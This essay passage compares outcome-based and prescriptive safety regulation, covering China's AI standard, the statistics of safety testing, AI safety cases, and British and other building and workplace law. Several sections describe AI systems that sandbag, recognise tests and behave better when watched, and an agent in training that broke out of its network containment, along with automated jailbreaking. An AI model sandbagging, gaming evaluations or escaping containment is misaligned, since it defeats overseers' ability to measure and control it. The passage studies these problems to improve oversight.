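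The cost is low for a company of any size. ChinaTalk's reporter posed as a student start-up and asked vendors on Taobao, a shopping site, for quotes. The vendors offered to prepare the full filing for 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000). One promised the documents in 15 working days, with a refund if the regulator rejected them. Official review then takes two to five months, and that delay probably hurts a small company more than the fee does.

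This supports the premise that inspectors can easily check a named method, at least for the keyword list and the questions, which they can open and count. Training data is harder to check. Chinese lawyers told Bit Wise that the rules on tracing its origin are hard to enforce, and an anonymous technology worker in Beijing has argued that companies can use non-compliant data and conceal it. In its introduction to the 2025 text, CSET also doubts whether regulators can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry. The vendors' offer to write the safety documents while the client works on the model is a little worrying too, because the people who understand the documents may not be the people who build the system.

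It is hard to say how much of the adoption came from naming methods. The officials' tests give companies a strong reason to control their models' answers, regardless of the standard's keyword requirements. Several of the compliance services also grew out of existing cybersecurity products, so some of the techniques were probably already in use. The standard's main contribution was most likely speed, because small companies could see what to build and vendors what to sell.

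In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba, one of the standard's drafters, called for fewer controls on training data and more reliance on restricting what models produce. Supporters of outcome-based requirements would expect a capable developer to want this freedom over its methods, though looser data rules would also save Alibaba money.

### Whether old methods will stay too long

The weekly and monthly updates refresh the contents of a method but don't replace the method, which can still become outdated. A developer can add new banned phrases to its keyword library every week without asking whether a keyword library is still a good idea. For models that run on a user's own device, for example, the main text of the 2025 standard requires developers to review output with "technologies such as keyword libraries" and to update the libraries regularly. "Such as" allows a better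 method, but a cautious compliance officer will probably install the keyword library.

So far this is more a concern about incentives than an observed harm. None of the accounts above describes a developer that kept a worse filter because of the standard. Both versions of the standard include classifiers as well as keywords, and the company BotSmart sells a service that uses its own model to grade other models' answers.

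The standard will probably work less well for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. ChinaTalk argues that keyword lists and fixed questions suit them poorly. An agent could send a payment to the wrong person without producing a forbidden word.

The committee is writing more standards in response. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), from a European office that follows Chinese standardisation, describes two that would be mandatory. One covers chatbots that imitate human companions, and the committee's working group expects approval for publication in April 2027. The other covers agents, with provisions on permissions, human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown. Some participants objected that the technology is immature and that binding rules could hold back innovation. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification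 and Grading Standard* (2026) describes another TC260 draft, released in July 2026, that sorts AI applications into five risk levels. GB/T 45654-2025 remains the standard used for registration.

Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities have begun building a state-led benchmark for large models. If regulators used it for registration, developers could no longer pass by writing easy questions for themselves, but they would have a reason to tune their models to the official ones.

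### Risks outside the list

One sentence in TC260-003 told providers to watch for more distant dangers: AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document included no test for any of these. The May 2024 draft and the 2025 standard both omit the sentence. An official could perhaps treat a question about making a pathogen as a matter of national security, which is on the list, but developers don't have to write such a question.

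Developers' work seems to follow the list. ChinaTalk finds that regulators have concentrated on political and social content, and that officials have responded little to leading Chinese companies' weak results on tests of weapons misuse and misalignment. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing research organisation Concordia AI, reports that a state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The same think tank ranks loss of control over AI as a medium-to-low priority, so the regulators' focus may come more from a considered view of the risks than from how they wrote the rule.

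The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives DeepSeek, one of the standard's drafters, a failing grade for safety. It would be a mistake to blame the standard, because the American company xAI and the French company Mistral, whose home markets are not under Chinese rules, also failed.

China addresses these risks more openly in non-binding documents. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, added loss of control to the committee's map of risks. Seventeen Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments, and ten of them contributed to the generative AI standards. In February 2026, thirteen companies signed a further set on agents, as AI Safety in China reports. The committee and the companies evidently know about these risks, but companies don't have to include evidence on them in the registration file.

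The market that grew up around registration may still help bring new research into use. RealAI, which helps companies through the CAC's process, also sells adversarial testing and researches loss of control. The developer Zhipu has said that it uses NetEase's services to assess dangerous capabilities before release. The standard doesn't require that assessment, but Zhipu could buy it from a company that already had a business checking models for the regulator.

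## How a developer can show that a safety outcome has been reached

An outcome-based requirement works only if someone can tell whether the developer has met it, which is difficult for frontier AI. The worst harms are too rare to wait for and count, attackers change tactics when a safeguard stops them, and test scores depend on how thoroughly the tester elicited the model's capabilities.

Regulators have more experience with AI built for one task, such as scoring credit applications, than with general-purpose models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2026) why single-task systems are easier to test. The evaluator knows what the system is for and what kind of input it will get, and can compare its predictions with known outcomes. Another evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model has no single intended use,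 so evaluators try it on sample tasks, which are often very different from the tasks people give it.

### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose a rule requires that a model give dangerous help in response to fewer than 1 in 10,000 weapons-related requests. The developer sends the model n requests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, a clean run has probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

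(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| More than 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| More than 1 in a million | about 3 million |

A single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47,000 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. If an expert spent one minute grading each answer, 30,000 trials would take 500 hours and 3 million would take 25 working years. Even a perfect score on the 1,000 questions in China's standard would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%.

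Whether a rate of 1 dangerous answer per 10,000 weapons-related requests is good enough depends on how many such requests people make. A million would produce about a hundred dangerous answers.

### What goes wrong under attack

The calculation assumes that the trials resemble real use, but an attacker looks for requests outside the pool the tester drew from. Suppose a safeguard fails on only 1 in 10,000 random attempts. By the same calculation, an attacker who automates 30,000 different attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can then reuse the wording that worked and post it online, and the safeguard may fail almost every time someone copies it.

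It makes more sense to measure how much effort a skilled team needs to break the safeguard. But then each trial is a whole team's attempt, and nobody can afford many of those. If ten independent red teams all fail, the 95% upper bound on the chance that a similar team would succeed is still 26%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 30%, since it is less accurate for small n.)

Other assumptions can fail without any attacker. A developer might produce 30,000 requests by rewording 300 originals a hundred times each. If the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, the developer learns little more than it would from 300 requests, and the bound on the failure rate is nearer 1 in 100 than 1 in 10,000. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles. And a developer that repairs each failure it finds can't count a rerun of the same requests as new evidence, because it has tuned the model to them.

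More trials don't help with weak elicitation. Taylor and colleagues' red team trained a model, Cedar, to imitate a weaker one, and it would have done so whether it was asked 300 questions or 3 million. With 3 million, the tester would have had a very precise estimate of the imitated performance but still wouldn't have known Cedar's real ability.

### Scores that depend on the procedure

Even an honest test of an easy skill can give quite different results depending on how the tester scores it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 simple problems, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, in 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When a family counted only if a model got all four variants right, four times each, the same five averaged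 86%.

These models would meet a 95% reliability requirement under one procedure and fail it under the other. At least one model got each problem wrong while the exam was being designed, so the scores are weak evidence of everyday error rates, but the gap between the two procedures is still informative.

It also shows that real trials can be far from independent. If each of the 16 tries had an independent 97% chance of success, a model would get all of them right only 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher because the models solved most families every time and failed repeatedly on a few. With data like these, the 3/n calculation would give the wrong result if a tester counted every repeat as a new trial.

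How to score repeated attempts depends on what the test is for. A user can keep trying to get a model to do something dangerous, so a model that succeeds once in 16 attempts has the ability for practical purposes. A safeguard that fails once in 16 attempts, however, may be failing too often. Kelly and colleagues found that nearly all models looked excellent under lenient scoring but differed widely under strict scoring. An outcome-based rule that lets the developer choose the scoring method therefore gives it considerable room to choose its own result.

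### Volkswagen and the official test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had to meet an American limit on emissions of nitrogen oxides. The limit specified an outcome, but regulators checked it with a standard laboratory test. Volkswagen's software detected the conditions of that test and ran the full emissions controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving the cars.

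Cary Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* that Volkswagen evaded the emissions limit for seven years and abused the flexibility that performance standards give firms. That criticism is fair, but a rule requiring specific equipment might not have stopped the company either, because the cars already had emissions controls and the software turned them down.

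Firms can also pass a test without fraud and still miss its purpose. Coglianese gives the example of air bags, which American regulators first tested with dummies the size of an average adult man. Manufacturers passed the test, but their air bags turned out to put children and smaller adults at additional risk. Regulators then wrote a more sophisticated test. An AI developer that tunes its refusals to a published set of questions could make a similar mistake in good faith.

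### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently under test without anyone having programmed it to. To do this, it must be able to tell a test from real use, and there is now good evidence that models can. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real conversations, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each closed-source family the newest model did best. These scores also depended on elicitation, since asking every model the same fixed questions lowered some of them by up to 0.08.

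Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell, which leaves open whether they act on it. Here the evidence is mixed:

- A talk published by FAR.AI, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more.
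- Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open-weight models mention being tested more often and that this inflates their measured safety, as Bharadwaj reports on the Alignment Forum.
- *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary result by Knecht and colleagues, in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did otherwise.

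Some of the disagreement may come from relying on what models say. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a coding model to add type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) more often in tests than in ordinary work. They resampled its reasoning until no detectable mention of testing remained. A 7% gap in its use of type hints persisted, and the gap was 65% in a smaller replication with another model. A developer that searches transcripts for phrases like "this is a test" could therefore find none and still have a model that behaves better when tested.

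*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside organisation declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluations seemed unreliable.

Volkswagen's engineers knew what they were doing, so the threat of prosecution could in principle have deterred them. An AI developer, however, may have no idea that training has produced a model that behaves differently when tested. The remedy is still similar, in that someone has to measure the model in conditions it can't distinguish from ordinary use, or look inside it.

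### The safety case

Because of these problems, a single score rarely settles whether a developer has met an outcome-based requirement, though such requirements are still useful. A safety case combines several kinds of evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot substantially help a novice make a biological weapon". An argument explains why certain facts would make the claim true, and evidence supports those facts. The writer also records reasons the argument might fail, and answers them or admits that they remain open.

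Safety cases became prominent after explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, in July 1988 and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that the operator of every offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this compulsory in 1992. Nuclear sites and large chemical plants already had to produce similar documents. Offshore operators now had to explain why each platform, with its own hazards, was safe enough, and could no longer rely on having followed a list of detailed rules.

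A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft with a recent safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left many hazards open or unclassified and missed the design flaws behind the fire.

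The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has criticised the format itself, because people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Recording doubts partly addresses this, but only if someone other than the developer can add to the list, since a developer working alone may record only the doubts it already knows how to answer.

### Safety cases for AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) went further and called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or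 nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the layers of protection on which such a case would rest: the model's alignment, isolation from other systems, safeguards that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use and again before release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

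The same report describes an incident that shows why it helps to separate the claims. On 20 September an agent in training exploited a flaw in OpenAI's network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took about two and a half hours. The incident supported the claim that monitoring would catch a breach, but disproved the claims that models in training could not reach the internet and that staff could stop a breach quickly. With only a single pass mark for "containment", the company would have known much less about what to repair. OpenAI paused its most capable training runs until 1 October and added two independent blocking layers. It now has a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

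OpenAI wants shared rules that would require every lab to show that its safeguards work before exceeding agreed capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary, notes that the proposal does not specify how a lab would show this. A safety case is one possible way to do so.

### A short example

Suppose a developer wants to release a model without special safeguards against biological weapons. Its framework sets the level of concern at a score of 40% on a 200-task test, and the model scores 22%. The developer worries that a reviewer will ask whether the model is sandbagging, so it uses the technique that exposed Cedar. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on one correct worked answer to a task outside the test, then runs the test again on that copy. All the figures in this example are invented.

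| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test covers the steps where a novice would need help | Biologists can list the difficult steps | Outside biologists matched each step to several tasks | They may have missed a step |
| The model cannot reach 40%, even at full effort | Training on a worked answer would bring out a hidden ability | The score is 24% after training. The same training raises a copy built to sandbag from 20% to 58% | A model that learned to hide by itself may resist the training better than a copy built to hide |
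| The result will still hold after release | The model changes only when the developer changes it | The developer keeps the weights on its own servers and repeats the test after each update | Users may connect tools that add to the model's abilities |

With 200 tasks, a score of 24% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 30%, so even the top of the range is below 40%. The copy built to sandbag is just as important, because without it an unchanged score could mean that the training doesn't work on this kind of model.

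The developer doesn't have to prove that the model was honest. The technique was a poor lie detector in Taylor and colleagues' contest because it also raised the score of Baobab, an honest model. That matters much less in this safety case, because the developer uses the higher score as its estimate of the model's ability. If some of the gain comes from ordinary learning, the estimate errs on the side of caution.

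The developer added the technique to the file because it addressed a doubt about the second claim, and no regulator had to name it first. If researchers later find a better way to bring out hidden abilities, the developer can replace the evidence in that row and leave the other rows unchanged. Under a method-prescriptive rule that required a transcript audit, the developer would have received no credit for the extra work.

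If the score had risen to 45%, this safety case would have failed. The developer could still have argued that its filters would stop users from using the ability, but that argument would have needed evidence about attackers, with ten red teams and a bound of 26%.

### What the reviewer needs to know

A safety case can use any method that supports its argument, including a weak one if the reviewer can't tell that it is weak. The developer in the example could have submitted only a transcript audit. A reviewer who had never heard of Cedar might have accepted it, and the developer would not have needed to train on worked answers. But one who knew that black-box methods did badly against Cedar would not have considered the doubt resolved until the developer offered something better.

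A reviewer's knowledge of how methods fail may therefore do more to bring new research into use than a list of good methods. A paper that shows how an accepted test fails can change what developers submit even if it offers no replacement, but someone in the reviewer's office has to read it. That person won't have a settled answer to rely on, since *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus.

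The reviewer also has to ask what each method would have found if the claim were false. The introspection adapter, the self-reporting add-on, produced no confession in 67% of responses from known sandbaggers and 84% from comparable honest models. One response with no confession therefore lowers the odds of sandbagging by only a fifth. A developer might describe that result as "no sandbagging reported", which makes the evidence sound far stronger than it is. Many such responses from the same model would be stronger evidence, but only to the extent that they were independent.

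The reviewer needs the developer's records of how many times it ran the test, which results it discarded, and which failures it repaired before the final run. A score of 24% is weaker evidence if it is the lowest of ten runs than if the developer ran the test only once. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to choose their own measures as well as checking those the company selected. They also propose that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. In the example, the second claim would lapse if someone showed that a model could keep hiding its abilities after training on worked answers.

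To check the claim about sandbagging, the reviewer would need permission to fine-tune the model. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for developers, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internals to deal with cases where the model recognizes a test, whether or not its output mentions this. Apollo would benefit from more access, but the type-hint experiment supports its argument.

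Access of this kind is still uncommon. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible and place the best current practice at the lowest. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

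## Approved ways to comply in British workplace safety law and in building codes

With a safety case, the reviewer has to judge each developer's argument from scratch. Regulators in older fields often reduce that work with a deemed-to-comply route. The law sets an outcome, and the regulator publishes a method that it will normally accept as achieving it. A firm may use another method but must then show that it works. British workplace safety law has worked this way since 1974, and building codes in several countries work in much the same way.

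### The duty to do what is reasonably practicable

In 1970 the British government asked a committee under Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to review workplace safety law. The committee reported in 1972. It counted nine main groups of statutes and nearly 500 sets of regulations under them, and its first complaint was that there was too much law. Detailed rules went out of date, were slow to amend, and encouraged people to think of safety as the inspector's job. Robens wanted a few general duties, supported by codes of practice that would be easier to revise.

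Parliament largely agreed. Section 2 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires an employer to ensure its employees' health, safety and welfare "so far as is reasonably practicable". Section 3 gives employers a similar duty towards other people whom the work puts at risk.

The courts had already interpreted that phrase in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). A miner had died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and the Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if that sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. It found for the miner's widow because the Board had not shown such a disproportion for the roadway where he died. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive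 (HSE), still cites the case in its guide for inspectors, *Proving the offence*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that fitting guards to a thousand machines would prevent one death, and that a death counts as a loss of £2 million. The expected benefit of each guard is £2,000, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would let the employer refuse a guard costing £2,001. Under the Edwards test the employer must be willing to pay more than that, but the judgment doesn't specify how much more. The limit is £6,000 if "gross" means three times the benefit, and £20,000 if it means ten times.

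In principle, this duty encourages the use of new methods. If an inventor cuts the price of the guard from £30,000 to £5,000, an employer who could lawfully do without it last year may have to buy it this year, without any change to the law. Some stricter duties use the word "practicable" alone. Under these, an employer cannot reject a measure because of its cost, and HSE explains that the measure need only be possible "in the light of current knowledge and invention".

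### How a breach of the code shifts the burden of proof

Section 16 lets HSE approve a code of practice, whether HSE or someone else wrote it. Before approving a code or a revision to one, HSE must consult other government bodies and get a minister's consent. Codes are therefore easier to change than statutes but harder to change than web pages.

Breaking an approved code is not an offence in itself. Under section 17, the breach has legal effect when a firm is on trial for breaking the underlying duty. Suppose an approved code specifies a fixed fence around every sawmill blade. One mill instead uses a light curtain, which stops the blade when a hand crosses a beam. An inspector objects, and the case goes to court.

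1. The prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that the mill exposed its workers to a risk. As Insurance Day's *Defence of reasonable practicability* notes, it doesn't have to identify specific breaches of duty.
2. It points to the part of the code about fences and proves that the mill had none.
3. The court must now take it as proved that the mill failed to guard the blade properly, unless the mill satisfies the court that it met the duty in another way.
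4. The mill brings its evidence. If a hand moves at two metres per second and the blade takes 0.2 seconds to stop, the curtain must be at least 40 centimetres from the blade. The mill can produce measurements of both, maintenance records and an engineer to explain them.
5. The mill wins the point if its account is more likely than not. It doesn't have to meet the prosecution's higher standard of proof.

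Even without an approved code, the mill would have had to prove any claim that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Section 40 places that burden on the defendant, and the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2002. The approved code adds a concrete description of what doing more would have meant.

A mill with a fence can defend itself much more easily. HSE's codes carry a notice that people who follow the advice will be doing enough to comply with the law on the matters covered, although section 17 doesn't promise them immunity. A mill with a curtain therefore needs an expert witness that a mill with a fence does not, even if the curtain is the safer device.

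An AI developer under a similar code would face the same choice. If the code listed transcript audits as a check for sandbagging, a developer that preferred training on worked answers would have to prove that this method was effective, while a competitor that ran only the audit would not. A cautious developer would probably use both.

Deaths of employees at work fell from about 650 in 1974 to well under 200 a year in the 2020s. The Act probably caused some of this decline, but Britain also closed nearly all its coal mines and much of its heavy industry. The totals also can't be used to tell whether employers adopted new methods or just took more care with old ones.

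### The approved route in building codes

| | Outcome | Approved route | Effect of following it | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | Requirements in the Building Regulations | Approved Documents | Tends to show compliance | Any method that meets the requirement |
| Australia | Performance Requirements | Deemed-to-Satisfy Solution | Counts as compliance | Performance Solution |
| New Zealand | Clauses of the Building Code | Acceptable Solution | Council must accept it | Alternative solution |

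England gives its guidance the least legal weight. The Building Act 1984 lets a minister approve documents as "practical guidance", as quoted in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024). The law firm Devonshires stresses in *The Inquiry* that following an Approved Document only tends to support a claim of compliance. In Australia, a builder who follows the approved provisions has complied. The two Australian routes can also be combined in one building, according to the Australian Building Codes Board's *Using assessment methods* (2023). The board describes the approved provisions as using well-known, established techniques, so a new product will usually start outside them.

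### A timber tower on both routes

Cross-laminated timber is a thick panel of boards glued in layers at right angles. In 2012 the developer Lendlease used it to build Forté, a ten-storey block of flats in Melbourne. At the time, Australia's approved provisions allowed timber apartment buildings of only about three storeys, so Lendlease had to take the alternative route.

A designer who takes that route today first agrees a brief with the people concerned, such as the building surveyor and the fire service. The brief sets out which requirements the design must meet and how everyone will judge the result. The designer then does the analysis, evaluates the results and writes a report. The Victorian Building Authority's *Methods of demonstrating compliance with NCC 2022* (2023) lists the evidence that can support the report, including product certificates, reports from accredited laboratories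 and certificates from engineers.

For a timber floor, much of the argument would be about charring. Wood chars at roughly 0.65 millimetres a minute, so a 90-minute fire would consume just under 60 millimetres. If the rest of the panel can carry the load, the floor should stand. But glued layers can fall off in a fire and expose fresh wood, so a sensible surveyor would want a furnace test of the actual panel as well as the calculation. The surveyor decides, and Access Canberra's *Performance Solution Requirements* states that builders need approval before construction. It also identifies as a problem repair work that departed from the original approval without the amended documents.

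In 2016 the Australian code gained approved provisions for timber buildings with an effective height of up to 25 metres, about eight storeys, as long as the builder covers the timber with fire-protective board and installs sprinklers. A surveyor can now check the drawings against the provisions without knowing the theory of how timber chars. The timber industry's research body supplied the evidence once, for everyone. This is about the best example of research uptake that the route offers. A pioneer used the alternative route, and four years later an ordinary builder could use a version of the same method without having to make a special argument for it.

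England may move the other way. Between March and July 2026, the Building Safety Regulator consulted on a threshold beyond which designers should not apply its fire guidance to buildings with combustible structures (*Review of Approved Document B*). Designers could still propose a timber tower but would have to justify it separately. That seems to me like sound engineering if the guidance assumes a structure that doesn't burn, though it will make timber buildings more expensive to approve.

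### Who pays for the proof

There seem to be no national figures for any of the three countries on how often builders take the alternative route or what it costs them. The Australian board surveyed practitioners in 2019 about how they prepared Performance Solutions, according to ABCB's *Consultation RIS*, and then introduced the four-step process. ABCB's *Performance solution process* describes the work as "largely unregulated" until recently, which may be why no figures were collected. The Housing Industry Association, a trade body, cites consultants who valued Australia's national, performance-based code at about A$1 billion a year in 2012 money and thought it was achieving only half its potential (HIA 2023). That figure covers the whole code, including the benefit of uniform rules across states, so it doesn't show how well new products do.

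Suppose a new wall panel saves A$20,000 per building. If every surveyor requires a new report costing A$60,000, nobody will buy the panel. If the manufacturer can get a single certificate, valid everywhere, for A$200,000, the savings cover it after ten buildings. If the panel then enters the approved provisions, competitors can sell similar panels without paying for the original tests. Entering the approved provisions does the most for adoption, but it also gives each manufacturer a reason to wait for a competitor to go first. The timber industry avoided this problem by paying for the work jointly.

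New Zealand has the best evidence that such costs keep products out. Its Commerce Commission studied the market for building supplies in 2022. *Commerce Commission finds supply of building products not working as well as it could*, from MBIE, the ministry responsible for building, reports that the regulatory system gave designers, builders and the authorities that issue consents an incentive to favour familiar products. The Commission's *Residential building supplies market study Executive summary* (2022) cites a plasterboard shortage that showed how few alternatives builders had. Rebates paid to merchants also held back competition, so regulation was only part of the cause. MBIE's earlier *Residential construction sector options paper* had warned that the complexity of proving compliance could keep new products off the market.

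The Commerce Commission's *Residential Building Supplies Market Study Recommendations* (2022) mainly calls for more approved methods, through additional Acceptable Solutions and a wider range of certification schemes. Adding approved methods makes sense as a way to support innovation when the alternative is to persuade one council at a time.

Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues (2019) similarly argue in *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* that equivalence clauses and waivers add search costs and uncertainty, and that firms are unlikely to innovate as much under them as under a true outcome-based rule. They acknowledge that small firms may prefer to be told what to do. An approved route serves those firms well, and they may make up most of the market.

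### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code in 1992. Over the following years, builders put up many houses with a smooth, plaster-like cladding fixed directly to the frame. Water got in behind the cladding and, without a drainage cavity, could not get out. Regulatory Toolkit's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the trapped water rotted whatever it touched, especially untreated timber framing.

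In 2009 the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 homes were affected. Their "consensus" figure was 42,000, about one in eight homes built in the period. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) gives the estimated liability as NZ$11.3 billion. Owners had repaired only about 3,500 homes by then, according to the NZ Herald. The consensus figure may well be too low. Building Today's *Weathertightness* reports that it applied failure rates only to homes classed as high-risk, while some experts expected at least 80% of homes with these claddings to fail within 15 years.

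Earlier reviews blamed the performance-based law itself for the leaks. Clause E2 of the 1992 code required roofs and exterior walls to keep out water that could damage the building. Bennear and Coglianese's explanation in The Regulatory Review, that the code set no outcome for weatherproofing, is therefore mistaken. Regulators had required the right outcome, but tens of thousands of houses did not achieve it.

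The two parts of the fault were accepted by different routes. Untreated framing was allowed under the approved route, because the national timber standard permitted it from 1995 and the Acceptable Solution for durability later referred to that standard. Many of the claddings took the alternative route, and councils and private certifiers often accepted them on weak evidence. Untreated timber lasts well enough if the wall stays dry, and treated timber would have survived longer in the walls that got wet, but nobody was responsible for considering the framing and cladding together.

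Hunn, Bond and Kernohan had to consider faults in both the code and the approved guidance for their *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (2002), and an addendum covered how officials had administered them. The reforms concentrated on approved methods and checking. According to a presentation for the ICC, an American body that writes building codes, a 2003 revision of the timber standard stopped allowing untreated timber in exterior walls, and a new Building Act followed in 2004. The code itself had changed since 1991 only for structure and fire, so the required outcome for weatherproofing stayed the same. *Dry home costs $2500 more* (Landlords.co.nz, 2004) reported that more detailed construction rules, launched in June 2004, would add about $2,500 to the cost of a house and save about $800 million in repairs. That saving would cover the added cost of 320,000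 houses.

The crisis probably also explains some of the caution that the Commerce Commission found twenty years later, because councils that have paid to repair novel cladding have good reason to ask for familiar products. Under one proposal for sharing the repair bill, councils would have paid 26% and central government 10%.

### Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the building with polyethylene-cored aluminium panels over combustible insulation. The external walls failed to meet the Building Regulations' requirement that they "adequately resist the spread of fire".

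Approved Document B, the fire guidance, allowed outer surfaces rated "Class 0" in small-scale tests of how a surface burns. A panel with an aluminium skin can do well in those tests even if its core burns fiercely. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found in 2024 that the government had known of the danger since 2001, when such panels burned violently in a large-scale test, but had neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The inquiry also concluded that the guidance lacked the information needed to design buildings that are safe in fire. According to Devonshires, construction professionals generally believed that following the guidance was enough to comply with the law.

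The refurbishment didn't follow the guidance properly either. The insulation was too combustible for the route that judged each component separately, and the other main route required a test of the complete wall, which nobody had done. Manufacturers had misled their customers about fire tests, and the local council's building control department issued a completion certificate.

Dame Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE, reviewed the system for the government and published her final report in 2018. She found that people often didn't read the regulations and guidance or misunderstood them, that the industry put speed and low cost ahead of safety, and that enforcement was weak. She still wanted to keep an outcome-based system, with a stronger regulator for high-rise buildings and an industry that took more responsibility for its own guidance. She did not recommend banning combustible cladding,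 but ministers banned it in December 2018 on new residential buildings over 18 metres.

### Open methods, weak checking or poor guidance

Making the approved guidance compulsory would have prevented only part of each disaster, which suggests that freedom of method was not the main cause. New Zealand would have kept out many of the claddings but still allowed untreated framing. At Grenfell, the insulation would have been clearly unlawful, but the panels would still have had their Class 0 rating.

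A better prescriptive rule, such as the 2018 ban, would have kept the panels off the tower. This is a serious argument for prescription, and the best one here. But it assumes officials would have written the better rule in time. The British government had the evidence to write it in 2001 but left the old test in place for sixteen years.

Poor guidance therefore explains much of what went wrong, and weak checking explains much of the rest. The Building Control Independent Panel, chaired by Hackitt, reported in 2026 that English building control still suffers from conflicts of interest, uneven capacity and inconsistent oversight. I think freedom of method contributed less than either, though it makes weak checking more dangerous, because an official who may accept an unfamiliar method also has to know when to refuse one. Forté, an alternative design, is still standing, and two famous failures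 can't show how often such designs go wrong.

England's reforms have so far improved checking more than guidance. Since October 2023, work on a higher-risk building has needed the Building Safety Regulator's approval before it can start, a requirement that BCLP's *Building safety updates on consultations concerning scope of HRB work* (2026) calls a "hard stop". The regulator left HSE and became a separate body in January 2026. The housing ministry's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* (MHCLG, 2026) reports that the government had completed 12 of the Grenfell inquiry's 61 recommendations by 25 February. In October the police sent prosecutors files on 54 people and 20 organisations, and Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) lists the ministry among the organisations.

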